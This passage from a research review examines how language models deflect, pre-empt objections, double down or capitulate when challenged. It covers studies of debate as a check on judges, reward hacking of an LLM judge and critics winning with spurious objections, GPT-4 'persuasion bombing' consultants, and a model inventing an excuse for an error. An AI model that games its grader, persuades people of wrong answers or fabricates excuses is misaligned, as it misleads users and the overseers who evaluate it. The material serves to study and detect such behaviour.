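| The same, as a debate coach teaching students | 0.6% | 0% |
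| Choose any one of the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Avoid engaging with the claim, no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| The same, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

The claim mattered much less. Averaged over all models and prompts, refusal rates for individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. These averages somewhat understate the effect, because two of the four models refused almost nothing. Claude refused 54.3% of requests about true claims and 38.7% of those about contested ones, but that gap of about 16 points is small compared with GPT-5.5's swing from 0% to 100%.

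Both models were willing to change the subject when asked plainly, but refusal rates also depended on the type of deflection. Claude refused 96.5% of plain requests for an ad hominem attack, 14.8% for whataboutism and 1.5% for a red herring. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern. Only the ad hominem prompts named a fictional opponent, so the models may partly have been reacting to a named target.

The low refusal rate for the debate coach request is less concerning than it looks because the models usually named the fallacy they were using, so a reader would recognize it. They did this in 89 to 99% of responses, depending on the model. Labels were rarer when the prompt did not name a fallacy. GPT-5.5 gave unlabelled deflections with no disclaimer in 9.1% of responses when the prompt named fallacies and 48.9% when it did not. The unlabelled deflections were mostly red herrings.

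The judges also agreed least often on red herrings. They gave the same verdict on whether a response contained one 84.5% of the time, compared with 98.9% on whether it was a refusal. Nobody has checked the labels against human judgments, so the figures for refusals are more reliable than those for particular tactics.

In DeflectBench, models responded to other people's claims on instruction and had no wrong answer of their own to defend, so the benchmark does not measure how often models deflect spontaneously. A model that refuses every request to manipulate an opponent could still drift off the question when its own answer is wrong, because there is no request to refuse.

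### Deflection without a request

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gives some evidence of what models do unprompted. The researchers gave models opinions from a Reddit forum for unpopular views, then read the replies that neither agreed nor disagreed. The models often discussed only the least controversial part of a post. Sometimes they validated the user's feelings without evaluating the opinion. GPT-5 also asked open-ended questions that moved the conversation elsewhere.

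These replies use some of the same moves as a reframed defence, but the models were avoiding a position rather than defending one. Many of the opinions also had no right answer, so declining to take a side was sometimes reasonable.

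## Answering objections before they are raised

A model can also support a wrong answer by raising an objection to it and then dismissing the objection. An evaluator who had the same doubt may feel the model has dealt with it, and one who had no doubts may conclude the model has considered the other side.

Persuasion researchers classify messages by how they treat the opposing case. A *one-sided* message gives only arguments for its conclusion, while a *two-sided* message also mentions arguments against it. A two-sided message is *refutational* if it tries to rebut those arguments and *non-refutational* if it only mentions them.

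Answering objections is usually good practice, because sound replies to serious objections give the evaluator more reason to believe the answer. It becomes a rhetorical tactic when the model picks weak objections or gives replies that only look like answers.

### Does refuting an objection persuade people?

*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises a meta-analysis that Daniel O'Keefe published in 1999. Across 42 studies, messages that raised objections and refuted them were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across another 65 studies, messages that raised objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05, probably because an unanswered objection gives readers a reason to disagree.

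Both effects are small. If half of all readers accepted the conclusion, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% of those who read the refutational version accepted it, compared with 46% of those who read the one-sided version. In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) compared all three types directly using 17 different messages and found the same order, with refutational messages the most persuasive and non-refutational ones the least.

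The averages are a poor guide to the effect of any single message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled all 107 results across both types of two-sided message, and the average effect was almost zero (−0.002) because the two types cancel out. Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273, so mentioning the other side could help or hurt by much more than either average suggests. Some of that spread comes from mixing the two types, but 28 of the 30 message design choices they reviewed had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative effects.

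The 2002 summary also reports that argument quality matters more when readers think harder about a message. A poor refutation should therefore be most persuasive to a hurried evaluator.

### Protecting a belief from later attack

Refuting an objection can also affect how people respond when they meet it again. The psychologist William McGuire compared this to vaccination, because exposure to a weakened attack might prepare people for a strong one. The idea became known as inoculation theory.

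*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports an early experiment on four health beliefs that almost all students accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. The 168 students read texts of about 600 words that either supported a belief or raised two objections to it and refuted them. They then read a strong attack on the belief, which used either the same two objections or new ones, and rated the belief on a 15-point scale. Beliefs averaged 12.44 when students had read nothing about them and 9.94 when they had read only the attack.

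| What students read before the attack | Belief after an attack with the same objections | Belief after an attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | (no objections to repeat) | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, then refutation | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutation, then supporting arguments | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Refutation alone protected beliefs almost completely against the objections it covered, but not at all against new ones. Adding supporting arguments gave some protection against both.

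Inoculation can protect a mistaken belief as well as a true one. One of the four beliefs was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for the general public. The refutations did not need to be sound either. McGuire told the students afterwards that the texts were propaganda and did not necessarily reflect the evidence.

In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment, which is similar to this one, with 679 students in the Netherlands. Some students read material defending the beliefs that antibiotics and investing in education are beneficial, and others read nothing. Two to seven days later, the students read an attack on both beliefs. Belief fell by 1.40 points among those who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among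 those who had read nothing.

The advantage is smaller than it looks because the students who read refutations started with slightly weaker beliefs. After the attack, they averaged 11.51, compared with 10.97 for students who read supporting arguments and 10.91 for those who read nothing. On antibiotics alone, reading refutations did not protect beliefs significantly better than reading nothing.

These experiments suggest that if a model raises a weak version of a serious objection and dismisses it, the evaluator may be less receptive when a colleague later makes the objection properly. This is an inference, because both experiments started with beliefs people already held, and an evaluator usually has no prior belief in the model's answer.

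### What models write

Suppose a shop raises the price of a $100 coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. Someone asks whether the coat now costs more than it did originally, less, or the same, and a model wrongly answers "the same".

The model could *dismiss a rival option* by writing that the coat can't cost more, since the cut was the same percentage as the rise. It could *concede a small point* by admitting that rounding might change the price by a cent. It could also *raise a weak objection to beat it* by writing that sales tax might complicate the comparison, then replying that the tax rate is the same for both prices. All three statements are reasonable, but none addresses the serious objection, which is that the second 20% applies to $120, so the shop takes off $24 and the coat costs $96.

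An evaluator who had written down the strongest objection, "20% of what?", before reading the defence would see that the model never answers it.

GPT-4 made the first of these moves in the pebbles defence by dismissing only the weaker rival label. The argument for a petrol car ban that Yeo and colleagues collected likewise mentioned side effects and then dismissed them.

These cases show that models write such rebuttals when told to defend a position, but not how often they do so unprompted. Ajwani and colleagues' labeller found comparisons between options in 79 to 90% of the explanations for common-sense questions, but the prompt asked for a sentence against each rival option. Comparing options also differs slightly from answering an objection. The persuasion experiments measured the effect of messages written by people, so they give only a rough idea of how much a rebuttal helps a model.

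### Showing people both sides

No one replies to a rebuttal written by the model defending the answer. Several experiments have tested what happens when evaluators also see a case for the other side.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false, in one of five conditions. One group saw only the claim, another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and a third saw the claim with ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation.

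| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanations saved time and raised accuracy overall because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. But when it was wrong, 65% of people's verdicts were wrong too. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they weren't telling them apart. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

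Another group saw a *contrastive explanation*, in which ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, without giving a verdict. This group relied less on wrong explanations, but was no more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

In one example, ChatGPT's second argument was against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT mentioned proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had visited. It also wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict the claim of more than 13. A careful reader can reject both points without knowing anything about Neptune, which makes the argument for the claim more credible.

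Neither argument responded to the other, so readers had to find the flaws themselves, and a subtler mistake could have gone unnoticed. Si and colleagues compare the format to a debate with a single turn.

### Debate against a single adviser

In a longer debate, each side can also answer the other. In an early test in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people hold one- or two-turn debates about passages from QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used. These debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

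Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results with language models as debaters. They also used QuALITY, but let only the debaters read the story, not the judges. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. Both formats had a 900-word limit.

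| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A program marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations, which should stop a debater from winning with an invented one. The single adviser had the same tool, so verification alone can't explain why debate did better. An adviser can still mislead a judge with real quotations, but in a debate the opponent can quote the lines that correct the false impression.

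Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive arguments. They had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most convincing. In debates, this made judges more accurate, because debaters with the right answer gained more than debaters with the wrong one. Judges became less accurate when they heard from a single adviser and nobody could reply, because advisers with the wrong answer gained more.

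The conditions favoured debate. The researchers used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, so the story clearly supported one side. The debaters also had information that the judges lacked. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat having judges answer directly when both had the same information. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for debate because an opponent can expose only the errors it can find.

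### People and weaker models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps judges who start with the wrong idea. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements in a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Unlike Khan and colleagues' debaters, the copies of Claude had no hidden source to quote.

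The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

The gain for debate is hard to interpret because accuracy started below chance. If the debates had merely confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. A second group, who read debates and then discussed them together, provides some evidence that debate did more than this. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and did not improve further with discussion, though the gain was not significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Even after a debate, people in the first group chose the false statement 42% of the time.

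Confidence stated after the debate was a useful signal of accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold.

Language models started with much higher scores than people and mostly gained little. The table shows their accuracy when nobody had told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
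|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of these models, were statistically significant. Debate can hurt a judge that already knows most of the answers, because half of what it reads is a persuasive case for the false statement. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with a single adviser, and adding an opponent seems to have reduced that drop only slightly.

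In another version, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a single adviser, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. This difference may arise because a debate always includes an argument for the false belief, whereas half the time a single adviser argues only for the truth. Because the models were told what to believe, their results are weaker evidence about sincere mistakes than the results for people.

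Other models responded differently to the same instruction. Among judges told to hold a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Whether a debate helps therefore depends heavily on the judge, so a developer would have to test each one.

### Training with a critic

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts, as Zhou's model did. This is a form of *reward hacking*, or raising a score by exploiting the grader's mistakes.

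In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

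Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, so the solver was learning to get wrong answers accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up after its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

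The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because developers use an LLM judge when they don't have the correct answers, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. With a weaker judge, reward hacking started sooner, but adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for this.

The critic could also mislead the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it learned to beat almost every answer, right or wrong, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate but critics won with spurious objections.

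Limiting each criticism to 150 words, with a penalty for going over, kept the contest balanced. But a critic that finds a subtle error may not have enough room to explain it.

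## Doubling down or giving way when challenged

When a model rebuts objections in advance, it answers only the ones it raised itself. An evaluator can also challenge the model directly, for example by pointing out a mistake or asking "Are you sure?" The model then keeps its answer or changes it, and neither reaction proves whether the answer was right.

*Doubling down* means keeping and further defending a wrong answer after a challenge. *Capitulation* means giving up an answer because someone challenged it, not because of new evidence. If the original answer was wrong, capitulation sometimes produces a better one by luck.

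### The four outcomes

Suppose a model answers 200 two-option questions and gets 140 right. The evaluator then asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, and the model changes 28 of its right answers and 30 of its wrong ones.

| First answer | Kept | Changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The model now has 142 right answers, so its accuracy has risen from 70% to 71%. It changed 58 answers, but comparing only these percentages would suggest that the challenge had almost no effect.

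Two rates are more informative. The *loss rate* is the share of right answers that the model gives up, here 28 of 140, or 20%. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong answers that it replaces with right ones, here 30 of 60, or 50%. The model kept the other 30 wrong answers, and doubled down in the cases where it also argued for them. When a question has more than two options, a model can also replace one wrong answer with another.

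If *p* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *L* its loss rate and *C* its correction rate, its accuracy changes by:

(1 − *p*)*C* − *pL*

Accuracy stays level only if the correction rate *C* is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the loss rate *L*, where *p* is the model's accuracy before the challenge. That ratio is 2.3 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so if the second model gives up 5% of its right answers, it must correct 95% of its errors to break even. Routine challenges are therefore riskier with a more accurate model, which has more right answers to lose.

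The evaluator can still learn something from whether the model keeps its answer. In the example, 112 of the 142 answers that the model kept were right (79%), which is better than the original 70%. Of the 58 new answers, 30 were right (52%), about as good as a coin toss. An evaluator who sees the model change its mind should therefore look the answer up. If a model gives up right and wrong answers at the same rate, the evaluator learns nothing from its reaction.

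### Consultants against GPT-4

The best-known account of doubling down is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They checked GPT-4's facts, pointed out inconsistencies and sometimes disagreed with it. The researchers logged every exchange and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies, according to Walsh in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. GPT-4 tended to keep its recommendation and defend it more intensely as the consultants pushed harder, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing".

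Accounts of the study give different sample sizes. Walsh, and Ferrazzi and Smith in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, report 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026) reports 244. A newsletter from the training company Skills4Good AI also gives 244 and counts 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's output. Most likely, 244 consultants used GPT-4 for the task and 72 of them challenged it, 132 times in all. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate its output, and reports 4,339 prompts, which would be about 18 per person for 244 people but an implausible 60 for 72.

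If this reading is right, the consultants who challenged GPT-4 did so fewer than twice each on average, and at most 30 could have done so three or more times. This matters because the researchers describe a three-stage escalation.

At first, GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support its recommendation. If the consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised effort and transparency, but kept the recommendation. If the consultant still objected, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, also mentions large volumes of unrequested data and analysis.

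The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. The reasons and checks in the last two columns are suggestions based on how each tactic works.

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did | Why an evaluator might accept it | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethos* (credibility) | Apologised for an error but treated it as minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the user | Admitting a small error looks honest | Asking whether the recommendation survives once the error is corrected |
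| *Logos* (logic) | Added comparisons and exact-looking figures, or reframed the analysis | New figures look like new evidence | Checking whether any new figure answers the objection |
| *Pathos* (emotion) | Agreed with the user, copied their wording and wrote "we" | The objection seems to have had an effect | Comparing the recommendation before and after |

Suppose a model recommends a brand because its sales are growing, and a consultant points out that the growth came entirely from a clearance sale. The model thanks the consultant, apologises for overlooking this, adds a table of competitors' prices and recommends the same brand. It has given no new reason for the recommendation, though the apology is accurate and the table may be too.

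A model can also invent an excuse for its error, as o3 did when it blamed a copying mistake for a number that was not prime. In one of Walsh's examples, GPT-4 apologised for "the confusion" and then told the consultant they had not provided any financial data.

### How much the consultants' study proves

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the Greek categories are dated and that the researchers studied a model from 2023. Downes also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and suggests that a student might reasonably defend a recommendation against a professor too.

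The study is weak evidence about current models because GPT-4 is several generations old and developers have since changed how they train models to respond to users. The study's categories also overlap, which matters more than their age. The researchers count conspicuous calculations as *ethos* and data-driven comparisons as *logos*, so a table of figures could be either.

The doubt about the correct answer is only partly justified. The case seems to come from an earlier experiment at BCG, in which the firm's consultants and GPT-4 both marked recommendations against a set answer and agreed more than 95% of the time. That shows the answer key was easy to apply, but a competent consultant might still argue for another brand. Without a clear right answer, it is hard to tell doubling down from a reasonable defence of a judgment.

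Downes also remarks that models respond to a request to "validate" an answer much as people do. This may be the strongest objection, because many of the consultants' prompts asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestion, and a model that responds with more arguments is doing what the user asked. The model errs when it defends a recommendation after the user has shown that its basis is wrong.

The consultants also chose which answers to challenge and how often, so the conversations with the most challenges may differ from the rest in other ways. The tactics in GPT-4's replies don't show how many consultants it persuaded.

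One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, attributes the behaviour to a design meant for "adoption and stickiness". A simpler explanation is that GPT-4's recommendation was already in the conversation, and a model's earlier text influences what it writes next. Observing only one model isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Tests in which models give way

Researchers who test models on questions with known answers often see them give way instead. In an early test called the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged a model's answer with generic disagreement that ignored what it had written. Kim and Khashabi (2025) report in *Challenging the Evaluator* that overall accuracy always fell. Questions like "Are you sure?" contain no evidence about the answer, so a model that is usually right has more to lose than to gain by changing its answer in response.

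Kim and Khashabi wanted to know why models give way to users so easily when they seem to be good at comparing two answers. They put questions from five multiple-choice sets to eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. When two models disagreed, they challenged one with the other's answer. About half of the challenged answers were right, and whenever one was wrong, the challenger's answer was right.

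One question was which fallacy someone commits by replying to an argument with "Yeah, right. Like that's ever going to happen". The correct answer was "horse laugh", which means ridiculing an argument without addressing it, but Llama 4 Maverick dismissed that as a non-standard term and picked "appeal to indignation". Kim and Khashabi could present this correction to the model in several ways.

| Form of challenge | What the model received |
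|---|---|
| Full | Another model's complete reasoning for "horse laugh", with a request to assess it |
| Truncated | The same reasoning with half of the sentences missing |
| Answer only | The letter C, with the same kind of request |
| "Are you sure?" | The question "Are you sure?" and the remark that the user thinks the answer is C |
| Assertion | A flat statement that the answer should be C |
| Divergence | A short, casual remark about the point where the two arguments differ |
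| Judge | Both answers side by side, with a request to pick the more accurate one |

Models were more likely to accept an opposing answer when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they compared the two answers side by side. They also gave way more often when a challenge included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casual challenges swayed them more than formal ones, even when the casual ones gave little or no justification.

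The effect of casual wording is hard to isolate because, in the published examples, only the formal challenges told the model to assess the information and take its own earlier analysis into account. The model may therefore have resisted the formal challenges because of this instruction rather than their tone. Either way, evaluators can easily add the instruction to their challenges.

The balance between right and wrong answers also affects how the experiment's results apply to ordinary use. About half of the challenged answers were right, so a model that accepted every challenge would have ended with about the same accuracy. If 95% of the answers had been right, and users had challenged each right answer with a wrong alternative and each wrong answer with the correct one, accepting every challenge would have cut accuracy to 5%. Kim and Khashabi separate the rate at which models gave up right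 answers from the rate at which they corrected wrong ones, so readers can apply the rates to other proportions of right and wrong answers.

### Disagreement that reads like agreement

A model may disagree with a user so gently that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this in seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by placing false statements in requests for information. For example, a student might ask for study resources, or a professor for academic papers, about the claim that sunspots increase every hundred years (the real cycle is about eleven years). The researchers also asked the models directly whether the statements were true.

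The experiment shows how models treat a user who is wrong, but it doesn't measure capitulation, because the users were not challenging an answer the model had given. Across five languages, models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the requests for information. They generally did so more readily when asked directly, so they sometimes failed to use knowledge they had.

About 29.4% of all replies, or 45% of those that pushed back, mixed pushback with praise or confirmation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.1% of all replies were mixed. Mixed replies tended to begin with the agreement. Some models objected with phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" where "is false" would have been accurate.

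These totals cover other languages as well as English. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. A language model labelled the phrases, and its agreement with native speakers ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good enough to show a broad pattern, but small differences between models may not be reliable.

In a study with 300 people, readers could mistake pushback for neutrality or even agreement, so a reply that pushes back may fail to correct a false belief.

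The polite wording causes the reverse problem in the consultants' conversations, where GPT-4 agreed with the consultant's assessment but kept its own recommendation, so a reader might have thought it had given way. Many of the models in *Pushback in a Haystack* disagreed but sounded as if they agreed. Evaluators should record a model's answer before and after a challenge, because its politeness is a poor guide to whether the answer changed.

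### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They had a model answer a question, gave it advice from another model, and then asked for a final answer while either showing or hiding its first one. Researchers can't hide a first answer from people, who remember what they chose.

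Models that could see their first answer were more confident in it and less willing to change it. Models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed with them. These biases have opposite effects, so a model can be too attached to its answer and also overreact to criticism.

Probability theory gives a standard for judging how a model responds to a challenge. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the answer is right start at 4 to 1, and the disagreement multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, leaving about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the odds would fall to 0.44 to 1, or 31%, and the model should switch. "Are you sure?" carries no information if the user asks it after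 every answer, so the model should remain 80% sure.

A model too attached to its answer would stay at least 80% confident after the adviser disagreed, while an oversensitive one would switch answers even though the adviser was right only 70% of the time. Both are errors, and an evaluator who sees only one reply can't tell whether the model weighed the objection properly.

The two biases don't fully explain why GPT-4 defended its recommendation while the models in *Challenging the Evaluator* so often gave way. In both settings, the model's first answer was in the conversation. But the consultants' task was open-ended, and their prompts often asked for justification, which encourages more argument. Kim and Khashabi's challenges named a rival answer, and the model had to pick from a short list, so it could concede by changing a letter, whereas GPT-4 would have had to rework a whole analysis.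 The models also differed. Testing the same model with the same objections in both settings would show which of these differences matters.

### What favours each outcome

In an experiment described in the University of Arizona's *Study*, seven older models were all more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement in one conversation, which the researchers call "reverberation". The answer a user gets may therefore depend on when they stop asking.

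Four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. This doesn't show how often they would abandon right answers, because a model that switches between two options whenever someone objects would also correct all its errors, while losing all its right answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by testing models with both corrective and misleading persuasion.

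DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model in the Arizona experiment, mostly because it often replied sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret those replies. Its ranking may therefore reflect how hard its answers were to interpret more than any willingness to give way.

Models also defer to sources that sound reliable. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models objected less to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. Such deference is often sensible. Shapira and colleagues found that it varies greatly between models.

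A simple objection works best when a quick calculation can show whether the answer is right, as in the sourdough question. A disputed business recommendation can't be checked this way, so a model can keep finding new considerations.

The strength of the challenge matters too. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, combine factual questions with persuasion strategies to make tests of how well models resist pressure over several turns. They use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability that a model passes an item is:

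1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability to resist and *β* is the difficulty of the item. A model with an ability of 1 would resist about 88% of the time at difficulty −1, 50% at difficulty 1 and 12% at difficulty 3. A single resistance rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how strong the pressure was.

Developers' choices can also change the outcome. In the talk *Persuade AIs*, a speaker recalls that a model at first refused to endorse the claim that the earth is flat, but later replied that everyone is entitled to their own belief and that it was not there to persuade anyone. This reply fits none of the four outcomes, because the model neither defends its answer nor gives a new one. An evaluator who counts it as keeping the right answer will overstate how well the model resists challenges, since the user no longer gets the correct information.

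These results come mainly from exam questions and other short tasks. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, who studied how conversational pressure leads models to accept falsehoods about films and novels, cautions that researchers don't know how models respond in broader real-world settings. KhudaBukhsh says uncertainty or expertise might change the result in areas such as scientific literature and health claims.

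### Checking an answer without starting an argument

An evaluator who suspects an error can avoid both biases by opening a new conversation and giving the model the question with both answers side by side, without indicating which is theirs. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that the model will be less inclined to accept an answer just because a user proposed it. A new conversation also removes most of the model's reason to defend what it wrote earlier. But the model may still recognise its own reasoning or prefer the answer with the more polished argument, so the evaluator should give both at similar length.

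Walsh recommends fact-checking outside the chat and using separate "judge agents" to criticise a model's output. Ferrazzi and Smith recommend a second model, another reviewer or a structured test. A second model isn't committed to the first one's answer, but it can still accept a persuasive wrong argument, as LLM judges often do. A source or a calculation is a better check where one exists.

If the evaluator has to continue in the same conversation, it is safer to give the model the specific evidence and ask what it changes. "Can you justify this?" encourages the model to defend its answer, and "I think it's C" encourages it to agree. In the brand example, the consultant could ask which brand the model would recommend if it excluded the clearance sale from the figures. The model then has to redo the part of the analysis that the objection affects, and the consultant can check the new calculation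 against the company's accounts.

Ferrazzi and Smith suggest watching for replies that grow longer or more confident after an objection, return repeatedly to the same conclusion or offer reassurance. These signs can't distinguish a bad defence from a good one, because a model with a right answer may also need more words to explain it. They are most useful as a reminder to stop reading and return to the original objection. If the reply doesn't address that objection, the evaluator has no more reason to accept the answer than before.

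## How tactics are counted and how often they appear

A single example shows that a model can use a tactic, but not how common the tactic is. To measure that, researchers estimate its *prevalence*, the share of outputs in a defined set that contain it. They write a list of tactics with definitions, called a coding scheme, and people or models, called coders, mark which tactics each text contains. The resulting percentage depends on the scheme and the coders as well as on how the models behave.

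### Building a list of tactics

Yeo and colleagues took their categories of tactics from both existing theory and the texts themselves. They began with 840 arguments from an earlier Anthropic study that let models deceive freely. In that study, five Claude models each wrote three arguments for each of 56 claims about social issues. Yeo and colleagues then had five models from each of the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families do the same, bringing the total to 3,360 arguments.

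They took Aristotle's appeals to logic, emotion and credibility from theory, which the consultants' study also used. They added three ways of distorting information: falsification, concealment and equivocation (misleading through ambiguity).

Two people and three language models then read each family's arguments. For every argument, each coder named the main deceptive pattern, explained why it was deceptive and quoted the sentences that showed it. One coder identified an appeal to fear in the claim that looser import rules would "open the floodgates to counterfeit, contaminated, or ineffective medications". No model coded text from its own family, so GPT's arguments went to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A model that codes its own writing may reproduce its own habits in the labels.

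Pairs of AI safety experts merged the duplicates, which left 79 candidate patterns. Five experts then removed those that were not both persuasive and deceptive and combined the rest into eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the argument does | Appeal | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or presents only some of the data | Logic | Falsification |
| Logical fallacies | Uses premises that do not support the conclusion | Logic | Equivocation |
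| Topic manipulation | Diverts the discussion, for example by attacking the opponent | Logic | Equivocation |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and leaves critics to disprove it | Logic | Concealment |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses feelings such as pity or hope to bypass judgment | Emotion | Equivocation |
| Appeal to social norms | Relies on majority opinion or tradition | Emotion | Concealment |
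| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors to steer interpretation | Emotion | Equivocation |
| Authority misuse | Invents credentials or quotes experts out of context | Credibility | Falsification |

Yeo and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the experts was 0.76 when they reviewed the patterns, 0.87 on which candidates to keep, 0.83 on how to merge them and 0.80 on which appeal each strategy used. These are good scores, but in the review of patterns the experts discussed differently worded labels before deciding whether they matched, which makes agreement easier. The scores also measure agreement about the list of categories, whereas a count depends on whether two people who separately apply the eight categories to a new argument would choose the same ones.

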